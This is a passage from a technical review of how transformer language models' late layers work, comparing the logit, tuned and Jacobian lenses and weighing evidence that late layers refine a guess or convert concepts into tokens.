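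The tuned lens is trained to imitate the model's final output, but it doesn't always reproduce the final answer. When Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing wrongly labelled examples, the accuracy of the tuned-lens readings peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the last, so the lens wasn't only copying the final answer. Training a lens this way also doesn't guarantee more interpretable readings. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where language models receive pieces of an image. The share of interpretable readings was 1.8 percentage points higher than with the logit lens in one of four model combinations, and lower in the other three.

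### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Instead of training a map to predict the output, it measures how the output responds to small changes. The Jacobian of the later layers is a matrix of slopes, which records how much each entry of a final hidden state changes when one nudges each entry of an earlier one. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

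over positions t, the same or later positions t′, and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. The reading is then

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a direction represents from its effect in any one prompt. Strengthening the "France" direction makes "Paris" more likely if the prompt asks for a capital, and "French" more likely if it asks for a language. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, these prompt-specific effects should mostly average out, leaving the word that the direction promotes in general. The average includes later positions because a model often stores information at one position for use at later ones, such as the facts it retrieves at Michael Jordan's name.

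The slopes are also less prone to the tuned lens's problem, though they don't avoid it entirely. A trained map learns which outputs usually follow from this sort of state, including anything that later layers compute. A slope shows which words would become more likely if one component of the state were slightly stronger. In the two-entry example, the Jacobian from layer 20 still turns (2, 0) into (2, 2), so this lens also gives "Rome" at 98%, even if the first entry means "Colosseum". Averaging over prompts helps only if the lookup happens on some prompts and not on others.

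The Anthropic paper compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Answering each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts on two sets. The paper also found that, on the multi-step factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept from the hidden state changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

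The Jacobian lens, however, was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The paper presents this as a feature, which is reasonable for a tool meant to find unspoken concepts, but it limits what the lens can show about late layers. Because the lens picks out words the model might produce now or later, the next token can rank low even when the model has already determined it. The steep late rise in agreement with the output that the paper reports may therefore be partly a property of the lens.

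The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept that matches no token may not show up at all. The output is a list, so it doesn't show how the concepts relate. In roughly the first third of the model the readings are mostly noise, and the paper doesn't establish whether those layers lack such concepts or hold them in a form the lens can't read. A small set of the lens's directions never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the hidden state. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the slopes stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier, so the lens is poorly suited to isolating what the last layer does.

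### Critics and replications

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives which directions the lens favours and checks the result on open models. These directions grow from layer to layer, persist from one token to the next, and behave consistently across contexts. A topic or a referent fits that description much better than the need for a plural ending on the next word. The lens therefore probably underrepresents grammar, and a middle layer whose readings are full of concepts may also contain plenty of grammatical information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws a related distinction between the other two lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, and the Jacobian lens, which characterises how a state influences outputs.

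Anthropic invited outside commentaries on its paper. The collection, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes an independent replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, of some of the findings on an open-weight model. On a smaller scale, the tutorial *The Jacobian lens* fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B and gave the model the French for "The season after summer is". In the middle of the network, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top, while the logit lens put both at rank 999 or worse. The tutorial did not test whether the model uses these concepts, and the prompt already contains the French word for "summer".

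A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports the opposite result. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. At the earliest layers, the correct answer ranked below 9,000th. The Anthropic paper gives reason to expect the Jacobian lens to be worse at ranking the next token, but the post also found it behind on the task where the theory behind it predicts an advantage. The small sample probably isn't the cause, since ten prompts were enough for it to beat both other lenses in Anthropic's tests. GPT-2 may be too small to hold many unspoken concepts, or it may be unusually well suited to the logit lens. The Jacobian lens's success on Claude doesn't guarantee that it works on the older models used in much of the research on late layers.

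### Effects that pass through later layers

A direct reading also misses anything that affects the output by way of later layers. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, work this out for features, directions that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from hidden states. Suppose a layer adds a feature v to the stream and two sublayers follow, with slopes J₁ and J₂. To a first approximation, the feature's total effect on the final hidden state is

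(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The logit lens keeps only the first term, which is the direct effect. In the other three, at least one sublayer responds to the feature and adds something of its own. Halfway through a 32-layer model, 32 sublayers remain, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, terms. The logit lens drops all but one of them, though most are presumably tiny.

Query Lens keeps all the terms. To test it, Lee and colleagues listed the 25 tokens that a feature should promote according to each method. They then set the feature to high values while the model ran on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and listed the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking. The scores below are the average overlap between the two lists.

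| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Query Lens's relative advantage over the logit lens grows with distance from the output, as expected if indirect effects cause it. For one early feature in GPT-2 Small, the logit lens gives a jumble of fragments, while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". The comparison is a little unfair to the tuned lens, which was trained on whole hidden states rather than single features. All the numbers in the table are low, and even the best method misses about 85% of the tokens that a feature promotes most. Slopes describe the effects of small changes, and a large change can have quite different effects.

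Direct readings also miss the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found to work through the norm.

### A late jump that is partly an artefact

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies two of the lenses to Google's Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to connect webs to spiders and spiders to their number of legs.

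The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. The logit lens shows generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers, "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The hidden state has apparently carried the concept of a spider for at least five layers before the logit lens shows it, in a form that the unembedding doesn't read. If so, the jump after layer 26 is mostly a change of format. The logit lens alone would suggest instead that the model identifies the animal about three quarters of the way up, and that the late layers supply content.

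The word "apparently" is needed because of the Colosseum problem. The direction that the Jacobian lens labels "spiders" might instead represent web-spinning, which leads to "spider" in most contexts. A reading can't rule this out, but an intervention can provide strong evidence against it. On a similar prompt in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic replaced the hidden state's "spider" component with "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Web-spinning has no obvious connection with six legs, so the direction seems to represent the animal. Nobody has reported the same swap for this prompt in Gemma.

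The case also doesn't support the broadest version of the hypothesis. Layer 21 is already in the second half of the model. The model may represent "spider" earlier in a form that neither lens decodes, or it may only identify the spider at around that depth. It may also compute "eight" late, even though it doesn't compute "spider" late.

### Which claims a lens can test

Of the four claims, only the one about timing is about readings, so it is the only one a lens can test alone. Even for that claim, how strongly a positive or negative result counts as evidence depends on the lens.

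| Lens | The final token leads at an early layer | The final token is missing at an early layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Strong evidence, unless the lens favours that token on every prompt | Weak evidence of absence |
| Tuned | Weaker, since the lens may have learned to infer it | Stronger evidence of absence, though a non-linear decoder might still find it |
| Jacobian | Evidence that the state promotes the word now or later | Weak evidence about the next token |

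Decoding a rare token from an intermediate layer with the logit lens would be the strongest evidence that the prediction forms before the last layers, and failing to decode the token there with the tuned lens would be the strongest evidence against it. Studies that use only one lens usually provide only one of these two kinds of evidence.

A lens can help test the claim about what kind of change the layers make, by counting how often the leading token moves to a different content group. But the lens's own bias and drift can look like changes of form, and the leading token may stay the same when the content changes. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" above "insect", but the unembedding has only one row for "bug", which covers both the software fault and the animal. If a late layer switched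 from one meaning to the other, "bug" could still rank first. The paper's method splits the score into features shared between tokens, and the leading features for this prompt do concern software. The counts are most reliable in the last several layers, where all three lenses agree, but counts from those layers can only support a claim about the final layers.

Showing where an answer came from requires intervening in the model's computation. If a reading at an intermediate layer gives "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model may have retrieved Jordan's sport or just guessed a common one. One test would be to run the model normally through the first half of its layers, then replace the output of each later attention layer at "of" with that layer's average output. If the model still ranks "basketball" first for Jordan and "tennis" first for Serena Williams, the "of"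 position already had the information it needed from earlier in the text by the halfway point. The late MLPs are harder to rule out as a source, because removing them also removes any work they do to turn information already present into a token prediction.

Testing the claim about extent also requires intervention, because a lens whose error changes with depth can put a boundary at the wrong layer. *The Convergence Gap* (2026), a good example of this approach, reports that instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, settle on their output at later layers than the pretrained models they come from. It treats its tuned-lens curves as estimates and checks them against the logit lens and against measures that don't refer to the final output. It then swaps layers between the two versions of a model. Swapping the late MLPs had the most consistent effect in both directions, but swapping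 earlier layers also had some effect, so the paper does not claim a sharp boundary.

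## The view that late layers refine a guess already made

The best evidence for refinement comes from experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 2025, and much of it doesn't depend on a lens. The idea developed earlier, in work on GPT-2 between 2022 and 2024, which found that the leading token often stops changing before the last layer and then mostly gains probability.

### Early evidence from GPT-2

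In 2022, Geva and colleagues studied how MLPs move a token to the top of a layer reading. In 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text, they looked for the update after which the model's final choice stayed on top. In a 24-layer GPT-2, an MLP before the last layer made that update in 1,579 examples. The ten neurons that contributed most to such an MLP's output each added an average of 1.3 to the winning token's logit, and the strongest of the ten added 8.5. When a leading token lost its place, the top ten neurons added an average of only 0.1 to its logit. So a token reaches the top because a few neurons promote it strongly, and it usually loses that place because another token overtakes it.

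Some of those 1,579 updates may come from layer 23, so the count alone supports refinement only for the last layer. The study also gives a reason to doubt that late updates mostly concern grammar. For a sample of neurons, graduate students looked at the 30 tokens each neuron promoted most and labelled any concept they found, such as drinks or relative pronouns. They found concepts at every depth and classed most as semantic rather than syntactic. If late layers mainly adjusted grammar, most concepts in those layers should have been syntactic.

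In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied phrases with only one plausible ending, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". The 36-layer GPT-2 large completed 392 of their 814 idioms correctly. For these, the final token started at a rank of about 3,000 on average and was near the top by layer 20, though its probability was still below 0.1. Its probability then rose above 0.6 over the remaining layers. Haviv and colleagues call the rise in rank candidate promotion and the later rise in probability confidence boosting.

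They then checked the phases in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium by setting all but the ten strongest MLP neurons to zero in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this to the first layer changed the model's answer for every idiom they tested. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, zeroing the neurons rarely changed the answer and mostly lowered its probability.

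This fits the refinement view closely, but idioms make that result more likely because Haviv and colleagues deliberately chose phrases with a single correct ending. Once "molehill" leads, a late layer has no plausible alternative to promote. The 786 facts that GPT-2 medium completed correctly also went through the two phases, but the average probability of the answer dropped from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues suspect this happens because most factual prompts can continue in several ways, and in 82 of 100 cases they inspected, the top five tokens included more than one correct continuation. If they are right, the last layers were spreading probability over acceptable wordings, which is also a form of refinement, though it lowers the probability of the leading token.

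Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, tracked the top five tokens in GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. They found that the first-place token tends to settle first, then the second-place token, and so on. In their illustration, "toy" takes first place for good at layer 44, "ball" second at 45 and "ribbon" third at 46. They propose that the model works through a series of tasks, one for each place in the ranking. A simple classifier could identify which task the model had reached from a hidden state with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

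However, the same order appeared in a GPT2-XL with random weights, which has no guess to refine. There the classifier scored 86%, compared with 33% by chance. The order probably follows in part from the definition of settling. The top token usually changes by swapping with the second, which changes second place too, so second place can rarely settle before first. The finding is therefore weak evidence that trained models finish choosing one token before starting on the next in rank.

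### The change halfway up Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They chose maths because earlier work had found that interfering with layers affects it more than other tasks. If late layers do any multi-step computation, it should be easiest to find in maths problems.

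Around the middle layers, updates shrink relative to the residual stream. The drop is steepest for attention, the only sublayer that can bring in information from other positions. Part of the decline occurs because the stream vector gets longer with depth, so an update of constant length changes it less, and weight decay penalizes the larger weights that would compensate. But these effects would produce a gradual decline, and the observed drop is sudden.

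The direction of the updates changes at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each layer's update and the residual stream it is added to. They read a negative cosine as erasing what the stream holds, a positive one as strengthening it, and one near zero as writing something new. The cosine is mostly positive near the bottom, then tends to be negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it becomes positive again, which suggests that the later layers strengthen what is already in the stream.

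A layer's update can have a positive cosine with the residual stream whether it strengthens the leading candidate or puts another one ahead. Suppose the stream is (3, 1), where the first entry supports "Paris" and the second "Rome". The update (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.95 with the stream and changes it to (4, 1), which extends the lead of "Paris". The update (0, 3) has a cosine of 0.32 and changes the stream to (3, 4), which puts "Rome" ahead. Both updates strengthen a candidate that the stream already supported. Csordás and colleagues add that a layer that erases one feature while writing another will look as if it only erases.

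The layer-skipping experiments are stronger evidence. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer s, and measured how much the update of each later layer ℓ changed:

change in layer ℓ = ‖u_ℓ − ū_ℓ‖ / ‖u_ℓ‖

where u_ℓ is the layer's normal update and ū_ℓ its update after the skip. A value of 0 means that layer ℓ did not depend on layer s at all. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, yet it affected the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore seem to do work that matters for the output without building much on one another.

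In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping most layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for a few near the very top. They conclude that late layers refine the prediction for the current token and do not compute intermediate results for later tokens to use.

Some of this decline is built into the transformer. Later positions can use a layer's output only through attention in the layers above it, so a layer near the top has few chances to affect them, and the last layer has none. The sudden drop around the middle is again more informative, because 40 layers of attention still remain.

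The skipping results are strong evidence against one version of the content view, in which late layers work through a problem in a long series of steps. But they are consistent with a late layer that retrieves an answer in one step and passes it straight to the output. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer changes the current prediction but has little effect on the other late layers or on later tokens. Skipping layer 60 would have the same effects if that layer supplied "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in the city of".

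### Maximum effects and a second model family

Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect across all positions and prompts, not the average, because some late layers might be needed only rarely. This makes the small effects on later tokens more convincing, since even the largest was small, although ten prompts may have missed the rare cases. It makes the effects on the current token less convincing, because a late layer that mattered for one token in a thousand could look as important as one that mattered for all of them.

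The experiments measure change in the output as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities, which does not show whether the leading token changed. A skip that moves the top two tokens from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.65 and 0.35 gives a distance of 0.42 but keeps the same leading token, while a skip that moves them from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55 gives a distance of only 0.14 but changes it. So the experiments show that late layers matter for the current output, but not whether they change the leading token or only its probability.

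Csordás and colleagues use the logit lens for that. In Llama 3.1 70B, its KL divergence from the final output and its overlap with the final top five tokens both start to improve at about the depth where the other measures change. This agreement is one of the best arguments in the paper, but the measures agree less well in another family of models. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and measured the depth at which each change occurs. The table gives these depths as a share of all layers, for GSM8K problems.

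| Model | Updates turn from erasing to strengthening | KL divergence falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 91% | 94% |

In the 14B model, the updates begin to strengthen the residual stream at layer 30 of 48, but for another 15 layers the logit lens shows less than a third of the final top five tokens. The lens may be failing on these models, or the guess at the next token may not have formed yet. Either way, on this evidence, later layers refine a readable guess only in about the last tenth of Qwen2.5. Hu and colleagues call the two lens measures somewhat unstable, and for one model the KL measure gives an effective depth of a single layer.

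Qwen 3 32B departs from the pattern in another way. Csordás and colleagues found that its early layers make little use of one another's results from previous positions. The model starts to combine information across positions at around layer 40 of 64, and most of this happens in a single layer. As in the other models, its late layers have less effect on later tokens, but much of the context reaches a position only well into the second half of the model.

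### Harder problems don't use later layers

If late layers did part of the reasoning, harder problems should make more use of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

depth score = sum of ℓ × e_ℓ / sum of e_ℓ

Here e_ℓ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ. They computed the score for maths problems of increasing difficulty from the MATH dataset, and for questions from the MQuAKE dataset that need increasing numbers of factual steps ("hops"). With 20 examples at each level, the score did not change as the problems got harder.

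Hu and colleagues compared everyday language understanding, grade-school maths and competition maths, and also found no consistent shift. They didn't find one in Qwen models trained to write out long chains of reasoning either, which suggests that these models get better answers by generating more tokens rather than by processing each token more deeply.

However, the depth score counts only effects on later positions, and late layers have little effect there on any kind of text. A late layer that supplied the answer at the position where the model needs it would barely affect the score. The null result is good evidence that harder problems don't shift reusable intermediate steps to later layers, but it doesn't show in which layers the model finds the answer it is about to write.

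In a separate test that bears more directly on the claim about source, Csordás and colleagues replaced the hidden state of one token after a given layer with an average, uninformative state and measured how much the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, every token of the problem mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, after which the replacement made little difference. By then, the positions that produce the answer had apparently received the information they needed from the rest of the text. If the model worked through the calculation in order, the numbers for later steps would stay important through more layers than those for earlier steps, but they did not. The results on a two-hop question were less clear, though replacements in the second half of the model again had little effect. These are case studies of single prompts, and they do not rule out that late MLPs look up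 a fact from information already at the answer's position.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether deeper models use their extra layers for something new. They trained linear maps to predict each hidden state of the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B. The best match was usually the layer at the same relative depth, so the larger model appears to spread similar processing over more, smaller steps. They compared only one pair of models, and a good linear fit shows that two layers' states contain similar information, not that the layers do the same thing.

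This behavior does not seem inevitable for transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was larger when the models had to predict only the answers and not the questions. This may be because the next word of a question is often unpredictable, and a model may need its late layers to spread probability sensibly over many possible words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic had only a marginal effect, which suggests that the behavior comes from pretraining on ordinary text.

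### First guesses and what replaces them

Gupta and colleagues make the most detailed case for refinement based on layer readings in a 2025 paper (revised March 2026), calling their account "Guess-then-Refine". They used the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages. The first layer has almost no context to use, so a very common token is the best guess. In Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the leading tokens at that layer are among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third at the output.

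About 80% of these first guesses that are common words are replaced by a different token by the last layer. When the first guess is a rarer word, close to 100% are replaced. This kind of refinement includes changing "the" to "Colosseum", so it is iterative inference, which is a broader idea than late layers adjusting the form of content that is already settled.

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens itself was producing the frequent tokens. They retrained it with the training signal for "the" cut to a thousandth, and "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. With the logit lens, rare tokens rank first in these layers instead. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing there, which is plausible given its poor record in early layers.

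They tested models on four tasks, including answering multiple-choice exam questions and labelling film reviews by sentiment, and found that models first gather the answer options and later choose between them. On the exam questions, Pythia-6.9B's leading option keeps changing in the later layers.

They confirmed the two phases by activation patching, which doesn't use a lens. They saved the hidden state at the answer position while the model labelled a review, then copied it into the same layer of a run on an exam question. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The depth of this switch matched the tuned lens's estimate in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, the lens's estimate was too late because "neutral" and lower-case letters took some of the top places.

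The patching result shows that, by the switch, the hidden state carries the kind of answer the task needs. But Gupta and colleagues counted only whether the output belonged to the right set of options, and did not report whether the patched state of a negative review produced "negative". If it did so from the switch onwards, the content would already be settled there and later changes in the reading would be mostly noise, but if it produced "positive" half the time, the late layers would still be working out the answer. Gupta and colleagues interpret their results as the model reasoning between the options in the later layers, which would mean that those layers decide content.

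### Function words settle before nouns and verbs

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which the model's eventual prediction first becomes the top-ranked token. The averages below are approximate, and both models have 32 layers.

| Final token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |
| One-token answer to a factual question | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
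| Noun, verb or adjective | Near layer 20 | Near layer 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

These numbers count against the broad version of refinement. With a top-one cutoff, its claim about timing fails for the average noun or verb, since layer 20 is in the second half of the model. It fails by more for the first token of a three-token answer such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of such answers takes the lead at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. A looser cutoff, such as the top five, would suit the claim better because it can only make these layers earlier.

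A deeper problem is that words such as "the" and "of" settle earlier than nouns and verbs, as Gupta and colleagues found. One would expect the reverse if the model settled the content first and adjusted grammar afterwards. At layer 10 of Pythia-6.9B, the leading token matches the final one about twice as often when the final token is a function word or punctuation mark as when it is a noun, verb or adjective.

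Defenders of refinement can reply that function words are easier to predict. A lens that always showed "the" at the first layer would be right whenever the model's final prediction was "the". Judging by the figures for Pythia-6.9B, this accounts for a good part of the gap. If 75% of first guesses are very frequent tokens and a fifth of those match the final prediction, then about 15% of all positions have a frequent first guess that is correct in this sense. Frequent tokens make up about 33% of final predictions, so nearly half of them were already the top guess at the first layer, before the model could have used much context. When the final prediction is a rare word, it was almost never the top guess that early.

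Frequency is only part of the explanation. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) examined how many layers a translation model needs for each part of speech and reports that more frequent classes don't always need fewer. Punctuation needed the fewest, even though it made up only 0.12% of the words, and nouns and adjectives settled fairly early. Nouns may settle early because the source sentence already supplies them. The beginnings of words needed more layers than their endings, much as the first token of a fact does in Gupta's results. Both findings are consistent with easy choices settling first, whether they concern content or form.

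A better reply is that the comparison is between different positions in the text, while the claim about kind concerns the order of events at each position. When a model writes "the dog", it predicts "the" at one position and "dog" at the next. "Dog" might become the top prediction at layer 20 because the model identified the animal at layer 19, or because it identified the animal by layer 10 and spent the next ten layers choosing between "dog", "puppy" and "hound". Similarly, at the first token of "New York City", the model must choose both a city and whether to start with its name or with a word like "the", so some of the delay may come from the choice of wording.

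Average layers for whole parts of speech can't distinguish these cases. A test that could would add up the probabilities of words with the same content at each layer and check whether their total rises before the winning word's probability does. Gupta and colleagues did not do this. The closest evidence on the order within a position is nostalgebraist's 2020 observation that GPT-2's readings often reach the right part of speech before the right word. This also suggests that grammar comes before content.

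So the reply removes a contradiction from the claim about the kind of work late layers do, but it doesn't support that claim. The evidence fits a weaker version of refinement much better, in which the model has a short list of plausible tokens by the middle layers and the later layers choose from it. That choice may already be obvious for an easy token, but on an exam question it determines the answer.

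### Geometry and proteins in 2026

Two studies from 2026 use the geometry of hidden states to describe how that short list narrows. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer they found the directions in the hidden state that the lens relies on most, and compared them between neighbouring layers. The directions shift over roughly the first 20% of the layers, stay nearly the same for the next 59%, and shift again over the last 21%.

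In the long middle stretch, the tuned lens ranks the final token first at a growing share of positions, reaching about 56%, compared with 3% to 10% for the logit lens. In the last stretch, the updates grow by up to ten times and the gap between the two lenses begins to narrow. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the model gathers candidates, then promotes one over the rest, then converts it into a form that the unembedding can read. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar late rise with the logit lens in models that fill in masked tokens, where early layers predict the final text poorly.

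In deeper models, most of the extra layers fall in the middle stretch, about 89% of them in Qwen2.5 and 62% in OLMo2. This fits the idea that added depth goes mainly into choosing between candidates. The last stretch hardly lengthens in either family, which suggests that it begins at a roughly fixed number of layers from the top rather than at a fixed share of the model's depth. But Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and their measurements would not distinguish a choice between near-synonyms, such as "large" over "big", from one that changes the meaning, such as "Rome" over "Paris".

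Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, do not use lenses. They ran six models on 1,024 texts and saved the last hidden state for each. At every layer, they then counted how many of the other 1,023 texts had a last hidden state closer to the text's current hidden state than its own last hidden state was. Even after the first layer, a text's hidden state is closer to its own last hidden state than to the average alternative. But in five of the models, hundreds of individual alternatives are closer still through much of the depth, when measured by ordinary distance. That number generally falls with depth.

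If a model only crossed alternatives off a list, none would return. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that this is what would happen if the hidden state moved to its destination in a straight line. Let x be the current state, y its destination and y′ an alternative, and define the margin

m(x) = ‖x − y′‖² − ‖x − y‖²

The alternative is closer than the destination when m is negative. The squared length of x cancels, so m changes at a constant rate as x moves along a straight line. Since m can't be negative at the end, where x = y, it can't become negative again once it has reached zero or more. A similar argument works for cosine distance, which compares only directions. In the real models, new alternatives keep becoming closer in direction than the destination, even at depths where the total number of closer alternatives is falling.

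Refinement is therefore less orderly than steadily narrowing a list of candidates. It is hard to say how much less, because two texts can have different last hidden states and still lead to the same next word. Some of the new candidates may differ from the final state only in the probabilities they give to words other than the most likely one.

Protein language models allow a test of this view without grammar or synonyms. They are transformers that predict amino acids instead of words, from a vocabulary of about 20. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the layer-skipping and lens tests of Csordás and colleagues to 26 such models from seven families. In most of them, skipping late layers again had little effect on processing at other positions. The amino acid ranked first in the final output often ranked first well before the last layer, while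 the KL divergence from that output kept falling. Siji and colleagues conclude that the late layers mainly refine the model's confidence.

In a protein model, a change in the top prediction always means a different amino acid, so the late fall in KL divergence can't come from spelling or word choice. A similar fall in a language model does not by itself show that the late layers are adjusting grammar. Even in protein models, the top prediction is not always settled early. In the larger versions of ESM2, the model family that is the paper's main example, agreement with the final prediction rises most in the final layers.

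ESM3 is the clearest exception. It takes in a protein's structure as well as its sequence. Its accuracy at predicting the effects of mutations hardly improves over the first 60% of its layers, then rises over the rest. In those early layers, its hidden states for a protein's sequence and for the same protein's structure are very similar, and afterwards they diverge. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common format, which leaves most of the prediction to the later layers.

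## The view that late layers convert concepts into tokens

On the conversion view, late layers take the content that earlier layers have selected and express it in the language, script, grammar and tokens that the text requires. For example, when a model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers might represent a flower without yet favouring the character 花. A later layer would then have to raise that character's probability.

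### Spelling out words

The idea started as a side observation in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper changed the formula that determines how strongly neurons activate, in the hope that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing. This worked fairly well in models of up to 40 layers. Judges who spent a minute or two on each neuron found a plausible explanation for about 60% of them, compared with 35% in ordinary models.

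Many early neurons responded to words that the tokenizer had split into several tokens. Some neurons near the output seemed to do the reverse, which Elhage and colleagues call re-tokenization. The model represents a whole word but can output only one token at a time, so late neurons convert the word back into tokens. For example, "stragglers" is split into "st", "rag" and "glers", and one neuron in the last layer fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely. Another fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, as in "nappies".

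Many words begin with "st", so the role of such a neuron depends on when it fires. If it fires only when the model already represents "stragglers", it converts a chosen word into tokens. If it fires on every "st", it applies a crude rule about which token tends to come next, and may well help to choose the word. Elhage and colleagues favour the first reading, but they give only a couple of example neurons, don't count how many behave this way, and call their whole picture of early, middle and late layers "very preliminary". A proper test would be to change the model's internal representation of the word and check whether the neuron stops firing.

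There is better evidence that models represent whole words. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats", into pieces ("ca", "ts") and fed them to Llama2-7B. By layer 15 of 32, the hidden state at the last piece was closest to the vector of the original word in more than 80% of cases. This share then declined, possibly because the state was turning into a prediction of the next token.

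Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues is more relevant to re-tokenization because it tests how the model writes words, not how it reads them. They gave the model new vocabulary entries for words that it normally spells with several tokens. They kept all its layers frozen and trained only two small matrices that adjust the new entries. If the last layers replaced a word with its first token, the last hidden state would no longer identify the word, and no new row of the unembedding could pick it out. On frequent Arabic words, the model predicted the correct whole word 40.2% of the time, while the original model predicted the correct first token 41.3% of the time, so almost no information about the word was missing from the last hidden state. On English Wikipedia text, the figures were 17.1% and 32.2%.

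So the last hidden state often still identifies the whole word, though less reliably in English. If re-tokenization happens, it seems to add a preference for the right first token without erasing the information that identifies the word.

### Choosing a language

Translation is a good test of conversion because the same concept has different words in different languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. They picked 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read off the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer.

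"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses the logit lens rather than a tuned lens, because a tuned lens would learn to turn an English-looking state into a Chinese word, which would hide the effect under study.

The 80 layers of the largest model fell into three phases.

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
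| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

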